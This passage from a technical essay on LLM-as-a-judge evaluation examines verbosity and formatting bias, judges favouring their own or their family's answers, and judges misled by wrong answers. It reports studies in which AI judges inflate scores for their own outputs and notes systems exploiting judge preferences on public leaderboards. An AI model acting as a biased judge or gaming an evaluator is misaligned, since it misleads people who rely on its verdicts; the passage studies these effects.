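Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is hard to distinguish from chance because the correlation was already high. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

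### Real quality can disappear too

A candidate's longer answers may win more often because they contain more of what the user wanted. The regression still attributes those wins to length, so setting the length term to zero removes credit the candidate earned. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that supports this objection. The analysis split win rates into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information an answer carries, and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. But it measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is. A digression would also score well on that measure, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more useful answer.

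The rise in the correlation with Chatbot Arena is some evidence against the objection. If the adjustment had mostly removed quality that people value, the ranking should have moved away from the voters' ranking. However, the adjustment could improve the overall ranking and still treat particular models unfairly. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes we want to compare models as if their answers were the same length. But a person choosing a chatbot will get its answers at their actual length, including any useful detail and padding.

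*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can estimate the effect of length only if each model gives some long and some short answers. If a model always gives long answers, its adjusted win rate is an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The paper suggests filling such gaps by prompting models for shorter or longer answers.

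Dubois and colleagues found that cutting answers short could inflate the length-adjusted win rate. They truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

### A correlation close to zero

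By 2026, verbosity bias seemed to have almost disappeared. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that sensitivity to length had fallen substantially, and recommended giving it less prominence when checking judges with standard pairwise prompts. They cautioned that they had used only one rubric and one measure of length, and that the result did not show the problem was solved in general.

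A more basic limitation of their measure is that a raw correlation combines the judge's bias with any real relationship between length and quality, and the two can cancel out. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers, with about the same difference in length in each pair. The longer answer is better in 80 pairs and the shorter one in 120. The judge gets all 80 of the first group right, but wrongly picks the longer answer in 20 of the others. The longer answer then wins 100 times out of 200, so the correlation is zero, even though all 20 of the judge's errors favoured the longer answer.

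A judge that makes no errors will also show a positive correlation between length and preference if the longer answer is better in 130 of the 200 pairs. Norman and colleagues cite the length-controlled AlpacaEval paper for their measure, but that paper uses a regression to try to separate length from the candidate's overall strength, which a raw correlation does not do.

A more direct test changes an answer's length while keeping its content as constant as possible. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) did this with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. All five judges that Soumik tested were also among the 21.

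| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest correlations in the larger study but the strongest preference for expanded answers in Soumik's. The two studies used different prompts and questions, which may explain part of the contrast. Soumik's scores also rest on the assumption that the expansions added nothing useful. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts out of 50.

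In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer short, so the longer answer was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a judge can recognise missing content and still reward padding.

### Long answers to the wrong question

In *The Unreliable Judges* (2026), Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues compared six language models with 71 human experts as graders of free-text answers. They separated length from relevance more drastically, by pairing answers with questions they were not written for. The models still gave long answers high scores after this switch, but lowered their scores for short ones. The models' scores also rose and fell with answer length and vocabulary variety, unlike the experts' scores.

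A long answer covers more material, so it may partly address another question by chance, especially if all the questions come from one field. That could explain some of the result. But the team also altered the models' internal activations directly, and concluded that verbosity was a major cause of the models' preference for AI-written answers.

Newer judges still favour long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement was between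 1.66 and 3.00 places. Ansari and colleagues could not tell how much came from added detail and how much from padding. The rubric for the physicians' questions included completeness, so some preference for longer answers was to be expected.

### Formatting, confidence and citations

MT-Bench's prompt doesn't warn the judge about formatting. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. This preference was larger than position bias for every judge, and larger than the preference for or against length for every judge except Llama.

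Headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two people are too few to establish what readers in general prefer, but the gap between them and those four judges is large. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include features besides length, so a benchmark could adjust for formatting in the same way. The same objection would apply, because good formatting is sometimes part of a good answer.

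Confidence and citations are harder to assess because their value depends on whether the answer is correct. Confidence does harm when a statement is false, and a reference helps only if it exists and supports the claim. Ansari and colleagues used a rubric that covers how authoritative an answer's sources are, but they instructed the judge to use only the question and the answers. The judge therefore cannot look up a reference, so an invented guideline with a plausible title might earn as much credit as a real one. A controlled test would add false references to some answers, or remove the hedges from others, and check whether the scores rose.

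### Do people share these preferences?

People sometimes favour longer answers too. According to Dubois and colleagues, the original AlpacaEval didn't control for length because its makers had found similar biases in the human data they analysed. The problem became clear only once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, where systems could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that probably would not work on people.

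*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how much people and LLM judges prefer longer answers. Six Rwandan clinicians and five language models graded answers to questions from community health workers. The table shows how much the odds of a higher score increased when an answer was one standard deviation longer. An odds ratio of 1 means that length made no difference. The last column converts each ratio into the probability of a higher score for an answer that would otherwise have an even chance of one.

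| Grader | Odds ratio | Chance of the higher score, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

The clinicians' slight preference for longer answers may be justified, since those answers may well have been better on average. Quality alone cannot explain Gemini's much stronger preference, because the clinicians graded answers from the same pool. The prompt also told every model to ignore length, but length evidently still affected the verdicts of three of the five.

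Williams and colleagues also had the graders score irrelevant content and missing information separately. All the models except GPT-5 were more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, but they showed no such pattern for missing information. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians' overall scores most closely of all the models, but its odds ratio for length was more than twice theirs. A judge can therefore be about as strict as people on average and still favour the wordier candidate.

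## Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge may favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues called this self-enhancement bias, and it is now usually called self-preference. Family preference is the same bias towards answers from other models of the judge's developer or model line. Adjusting scores for authorship is harder than adjusting them for length, which a program can measure by counting words, because nobody can rewrite an answer in another model's style and be sure that its quality has stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues gave this as the reason a controlled study of the bias was difficult.

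Zheng and colleagues instead compared each model's win rate according to LLM judges with its win rate according to people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team could not determine whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. Other preferences could also explain the figures. For example, a judge that favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, will rate itself higher than people do even if it has no bias towards its own answers as such.

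Whether judges favour their own answers matters for benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, where the judge and the baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo. Such a bias would lower every other model's win rate, and if the judge also favoured models from its own family, the ranking would be distorted too.

### Can a judge recognise its own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model then saw pairs of summaries and, in separate prompts, had to pick the better one and the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

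All three models seemed to favour their own summaries. If two judges agree about quality, the win rates they give themselves against each other should add up to 100%. For every pair of judges, the total was higher. However, a weak judge can produce the same result by guessing. If GPT-4's summaries deserve to win 70% of the time, GPT-4 may correctly give itself 70% while a weaker judge guesses at random and gives itself 50%. The total is 120%, although neither judge favours itself. Guessing is plausible here, since Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places.

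The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove recognition causes the preference. Both tests ask the model to choose one of two summaries, so a model that has learned to pick its own in one test may do the same in the other.

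### Four explanations

A high score for one's own answer has at least four possible causes, and only some of them involve favouritism.

The answer may simply be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract an outside estimate of quality:

DBG score = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the gold judgment gives it

The gold judgment is the majority verdict of three other strong models. It gave Qwen2.5-72B a 54.5% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen gave itself 52.3%, slightly underrating itself. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' verdicts without the gold judgment would suggest self-preference. The gold judgment is approximate, since it matched human verdicts on 74% of the 100 comparisons that the team checked.

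Recognition is another candidate. On this account, the judge detects that it wrote the answer and scores it higher for that reason.

Familiarity would work without recognition. Perplexity summarises how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges preferred the answer with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this account: when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting also removes cues a judge could use to recognise its own writing, so the result does not show whether the judge had favoured familiar text or text it recognised as its own.

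Finally, a model may accept a false answer when judging because of the same error that led it to write the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models share mistakes. Across 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Using one model's answers as the answer key therefore inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same provider.

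Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades every model against its own answers. It gives itself 100%. Another model also gets 80 right, including 70 of the same questions. Both models are wrong on ten questions and choose the same wrong option on six of them, so the judge gives the other model 70 + 6, or 76%. The 24-point gap comes entirely from errors and would appear even if the judge could not tell which model wrote each answer.

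### Why rows mislead and columns help

The table shows why we can't detect self-preference with the simplest test, which is to check whether a judge scores its own answers above those of other models. Three judges compare answers from three models, including their own, and each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the candidate wins.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
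| Judge A | 66 | 48 | 36 |
| Judge B | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Judge C | 60 | 48 | 42 |

A neutral judge would give A 62%, B 50% and C 38%, because A writes the best answers and C the worst. Each judge in the table adds four points to its own candidate and subtracts two from each of the others, so all three are equally biased.

Comparing along a row makes judge A look extremely biased and judge C look biased against itself. Judge A gives itself 66 and the others an average of 42, a difference of +24, while the differences for judges B and C are +6 and −12. Comparing down a column keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge. Candidate A gets 66 from its own judge and 60 from the others, candidate B gets 54 and 48, and candidate C gets 42 and 36, so the difference is +6 for all three.

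If *q* is a candidate's quality relative to the average, *f* is its own judge's favour and there are *n* candidates, then:

row difference = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (*q* + *f*)

column difference = *n*/(*n* − 1) × *f*

Quality appears in the first formula but not in the second. The column difference is six points, larger than the four-point favour, because the other judges also lower the candidate's score by favouring their own answers.

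Awuni and colleagues found the same distortion in their study of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge graded its own text, so the study measures family preference. The first two columns of figures give the percentage support for each family's answers. The row differences follow from these columns because each judge's support averages 50% across the four families.

| Candidate family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Row difference | Column difference |
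|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Qwen seems strongly biased and Yi unbiased when compared by row, but their lifts are identical when compared by column. The average by-column lift over the four families is 6.7 points. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026, although the two measures differ.

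Column comparisons also have a weakness, because a judge that guesses pulls every candidate towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak ones. The other judges gave Yi's answers 42.1% and Yi's own judge gave them 49.7%, so guessing could explain the whole increase. It could explain at most half of Gemma's increase, and none of Qwen's or Llama's, because the other judges already put both above 50% and guessing would have lowered their scores.

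Awuni and colleagues also tested two of the four explanations. When they added human verdicts as a measure of quality, the same-family coefficient barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382. They then measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Judges typically gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability of tokens in other answers. Adding predictability to the statistical model cut the coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, that reduces a judge's expected support for a member of its own family from about 57% to 53%.

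Familiarity is therefore closely tied to family preference, but Awuni and colleagues do not claim that it causes 61% of the effect. Models of one family may apply similar standards for a good answer, which would make their answers both more predictable and more highly rated. To test whether familiarity is the cause, an experiment would have to change predictability while holding quality fixed.

### Eight judges of the same medical answers

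Ansari and colleagues applied the column comparison to newer models judging their own text. In their study of physicians' questions, each of the eight models ranked its own answer along with the other seven, without seeing who had written them. The team's main measure holds each answer fixed:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own judge

A positive value means the judge placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. All eight values were positive, averaging 1.22 places. The average ranks in the table follow from the published win rates and biases.

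| Judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer | Own answer's rank, own judge | Own answer's rank, other judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
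| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

By the other judges' rankings, most of Claude Opus 5's wins were deserved, although win rates alone would make it the most biased judge and Qwen 3.8 27B the least. The other judges ranked Opus's answers second on average. Because no answer can rank higher than first, Opus's bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum it could have had. The measure therefore can't show whether Opus favours itself less than the two GPT judges do.

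Guessing could account for the results of the two Qwen judges. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place each at 4.5 on average, which would raise Qwen's low-ranked answers. Guessing could explain at most 0.2 places of GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of almost three places. For the stronger candidates, it would pull their answers down towards 4.5 and so reduce any measured self-preference.

The rubric made little difference to the bias, which averaged 1.26 places when Ansari and colleagues removed it for 100 of the questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation, but still positive for every judge. Length does not consistently explain the bias either, since judges showed less self-preference on their unusually long answers to physicians but more on their unusually long consultations.

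Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but that average includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favour other models in their family. More importantly, the physicians' review was incomplete. The comparison treats the other seven judges as the standard, and a judge could differ from them because it detects a merit that they miss. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since all eight judges differed in the same direction, but it could explain the result for one of them.

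### Votes for wrong answers

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. This is likely to be common, since a model that could not solve a problem may also grade it poorly. The DBG score counts such votes as self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had a DBG score of 41.7 points when compared with Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that chose at random would score about the same, 42 points, if its own answers deserved to win only 8% of the time.

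Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or worse than an opponent's, then replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to that opponent:

excess = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer)

If the judge is merely bad at grading the question, it should vote for both losing answers about equally often, and the excess should be near zero. The team applied this control to four earlier studies' methods, covering 16 models and over 37,000 comparisons. Here are some of the results:

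| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | open instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in this way to evaluator uncertainty, their term for the judge's trouble with the question. The figure matches the plain average of the reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, leaving out the four with GPT models on news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the other model's losing answer. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the high average does not depend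 on them.

Results still vary widely around the average. Llama 3.3 70B's excess of 23 points on MMLU is over a third of its original figure, and the larger Qwen models kept an excess on several tasks. Some of these samples are small, and Qwen2.5 72B's result in mathematics is based on only 20 questions. But GPT-4's preference for its own summaries disappeared on the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for its own inferior ones.

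The main limitation of the design is that two losing answers may not be equally bad, since one may contain a small slip and the other may be nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers with the same error as the judge's and got similar but less precise results, so a shared error alone doesn't explain the remaining excess. The control may also remove some real favour if the replacement answers come from the judge's own model family.

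### Errors the judge did not make itself

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found almost no self-preference when the error came from outside the model. They altered one fact in the source passages for each of 275 questions, for example changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and then each model checked every answer against the original passages.

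For each answer, the team compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of the other two models. Models caught the planted errors in their own answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. They were 4.3 points less likely than the other judges to flag their own answers that avoided the planted error. But those answers could contain other mistakes, so this gap doesn't show whether the models were too lenient on their own answers or the other judges were too strict.

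The fourth explanation does not apply here, because the error was planted and did not arise from the model's own reasoning. The judge also had the correct passage in front of it, so it had to compare facts rather than weigh merits. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would judge essays or their own faulty reasoning.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied faults that models had produced themselves. Their judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, some of which a program could check. The team measured how often a judge passed an output that had failed:

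ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a set of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, nearly all ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to predict whether a program would pass a given test, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B.

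GPT-5 was nevertheless the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that passes 40% of its own failures and 2% of everyone else's has a ratio of 20, but if its own failures are rare, its overall accuracy barely falls. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

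That control measures how hard a program is for judges in general, so it does not rule out GPT-5 repeating its own errors. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem and overlooked a special case when writing its program, it may well overlook the case again when predicting the test result, which would make the program especially hard for GPT-5 to judge. An objective criterion removes disagreement about what counts as good, but the judge can still be wrong about whether an answer meets it.

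With medical answers and more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by several points out of 100. Measured against the majority verdict of five judges, and after adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by almost 11 points and GPT-5 by between 4 and 5. The Llama judges were harsher on their own answers than on those from unrelated models. Judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. On IFEval, yes-or-no criteria produced less bias than direct comparisons between two answers, so a rubric seems to reduce the bias but not remove it.

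### Taking away the style and adding a label

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the judge's writing style from the test by having models select text instead of writing it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story items from the same 200 ready-made sentences, which described events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated all 300 selections on a scale of 1 to 7, with the name of the model that made each one hidden. The choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

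Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. To separate favour from quality and strictness, Chae and colleagues fitted this model:

score = constant + β × (own selection) + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + quality of this selection + error

The coefficient β measures the extra credit a judge gives its own selection. It was 0.181 points with all ten judges but fell to 0.003 after the team excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost everything one of two neighbouring scores.

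Judges like these can seem to favour their own selections. If a judge gives everything a 6 and its own selections are poor, it rates them higher than the other judges' verdicts would predict. Likewise, in the column comparisons, a judge that guesses rates its own weak answers too highly. Excluding such judges is therefore reasonable. But a separate analysis of all ten, which allowed β to vary, found large differences between judges even though the average effect was not significant. The average can be zero when some judges favour their own selections and others mark them down.

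Chae and colleagues regard the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each judge should have found its own characteristic selections familiar. But choosing sentences that somebody else wrote may not make them more predictable to the model. The experiment tests whether judges favour their own choice of ideas, so it does not show whether they favour their own prose.

In a second experiment, the team described the same selection to the judge either as the judge's own or as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Scores were 0.43 points higher when the selection was labelled as the judge's own, and all ten judges gave higher scores under that label. The team had matched the selections for quality so that who actually made them would not affect the scores, and it had no detectable effect. Compared with no label, six judges raised their scores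 for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's.

Labels also affected ratings of research proposals. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Telling a judge that it wrote a text can therefore change its verdict even when the text stays the same, though not always in the text's favour.

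Ansari and colleagues, however, found that revealing the models' real names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A likely reason is that the name "gpt-5.6-sol" marks an answer as the judge's own only if the judge can identify itself by that name, whereas "your own selection" is explicit. Real names also carry reputations. When Panickssery and colleagues attached correct or swapped source labels to news summaries, the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the labels on XSUM but showed no clear change on CNN/DailyMail.

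### Why the results can differ without contradiction

Strong self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study is compatible with almost none in the other two, because the studies gave judges different opportunities to favour themselves. Ansari and colleagues asked judges to rank complete answers overall. Many of those answers may have been acceptable, so a judge's taste in evidence, detail and style could decide the order. Selvam and Ghosh asked about contradictions with a source, which leaves much less room for taste. Chae and colleagues kept the models' choices but removed their prose.

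Roytburg and colleagues' 89.6% is a share of votes for losing answers, mostly by open models released in 2024, so it does not mean that 89.6% of the rank bias found in 2026 was noise. Noise pushes ranks towards the middle, so it cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top when seven other judges ranked them near the middle.

The causes of self-preference are less settled. Awuni and colleagues found that judges' preference for their own model family was closely linked to predictability, while Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity. A correlation with one does not rule out the other, because model families differ and a judge may recognise a text and find it predictable for the same reasons.

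The right remedy depends on the cause. Removing the words "your own" from a prompt eliminates an explicit label, but the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers without one. Rewriting answers in a common style can reduce the influence of familiar prose, but may change their content. Neither remedy helps when a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. The evaluation then needs a correct solution for comparison, or another judge that does not share the error.

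## Whether a judge can recognise a correct answer

The fifth premise of the argument for replacing human graders is that a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This is plausible even for a judge that could not produce the right answer itself, because checking is sometimes much easier than solving. Solving MT-Bench's equation 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 = 0 takes some algebra or a lucky guess, but checking *x* = 2 only takes substitution: 32 − 18 − 14 = 0.

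Many questions have no such shortcut, and checking an answer takes the same knowledge or calculation as producing one. To check the total of a shopping bill, a judge has to add it up again, and to check what an accounting standard requires, it has to know the standard. A wrong answer in the prompt may also mislead the judge, a problem the candidate did not have.

### Misled by a wrong answer

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, which made 20 comparisons. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

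| How GPT-4 judged | Failures |
|---|---|
| With the default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solving the problem first, in the same response | 6 of 20 |
| With its own solution, written separately, as a reference | 3 of 20 |

In one elementary problem, a customer buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The costs are $100, $90 and $90, so the total is $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 began its judgment by calling $295 correct. It then worked out all three costs correctly, but wrote that $100 + $90 + $90 = $295. When given the question on its own, GPT-4 answered $280.

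GPT-4 could evidently apply the method and do the arithmetic. But by the time it reached the sum, the text it was continuing already included the figure of $295 and its own verdict that the figure was correct. In another case, two candidates gave the same wrong answer to a simple logic puzzle about fruit prices. GPT-4 judged both correct, although it solved the puzzle when asked separately.

Solving the problem first helped less than one might expect, because the candidates' answers were still in the prompt and GPT-4 often repeated their mistakes. The third method avoids this by having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate prompt. Since GPT-4 writes this solution itself, the drop from 14 failures to 3 suggests that most of the failures came from being misled by the candidates' answers, not from a lack of knowledge. However, ten questions are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

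A judge's own solution is also useful only if it is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the GPT-4 solutions that MT-Bench uses as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, counting each turn as a question. They found that 15 of the solutions had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning.

### Pairs with one correct answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a larger test of whether judges can recognise correct answers. They took difficult questions that a program can mark, including college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the program marked its answers. They discarded questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and for each remaining question they paired a right answer with a wrong one. They also removed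 answers that the program had rejected only for their formatting. This left 350 pairs.

One model wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge gets little help from differences in style and cannot favour its own answer over another model's. The judge sees each pair in both orders. It scores a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. It scores nothing if its verdict reverses when the order changes.

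GPT-4o scored 56.57% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first, and 50.86% with a plain prompt. The scoring rule requires a judge to be right with the answers in both orders, so a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would score only 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. GPT-4o therefore recognised some correct answers, although Tan and colleagues describe its performance as close to random guessing. It still failed on more than two fifths of the pairs.

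By spring 2026, the best judges did far better. These are some of the results from the 21-judge study by Norman and colleagues:

| Judge | JudgeBench, raw agreement | JudgeBench, kappa | MT-Bench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 0.465 |

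GPT-4o's scores of 57% and 67% in the two studies reflect different scoring rules, not an improvement in the model. Norman and colleagues scored one verdict per pair, so a pair on which the verdict reverses counts as right about half the time, whereas the other study's stricter rule never counts it as right. Subtracting half the reversal rate from Norman and colleagues' figures makes the two studies roughly comparable. A reversal rate of 20% would explain the gap between GPT-4o's two scores, and GPT-4.1's measured rate was 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed 2.2% of its verdicts, so it would score about 94.5% under the stricter rule, which is still a very large improvement on GPT-4o's 57%.

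The table also shows that a judge's agreement with human preferences reveals little about this ability. Of the judges in the study, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa with human preferences on MT-Bench but the second-lowest kappa with the correct answers on JudgeBench.

GPT-4o wrote all the answers in JudgeBench, so Claude Opus 4.6's result does not show that it can check answers from models as strong as itself. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Opus might also do much worse on pairs made from its own right and wrong answers. The original questions have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some in training.

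### More time to reason

Norman and colleagues mostly kept built-in reasoning off, so the clearest evidence of how much it helps comes from Tan and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort with the same prompt.

| Reasoning effort | Knowledge | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
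| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

The gains were largest in logic puzzles and coding, where the judge can work out which answer is right. On exam questions that test knowledge, the judge got only seven more of the 154 pairs right with high effort than with low effort. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. A newer model may help more. Even without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 beat o3-mini at its highest setting.

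Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step is less dependable. Bavaresco and colleagues found that such prompts did not consistently raise models' agreement with people across their 20 tasks. This may be partly because some tasks ask for an opinion, so the judge has no correct answer to work out.

### Accurate because it accepts almost everything

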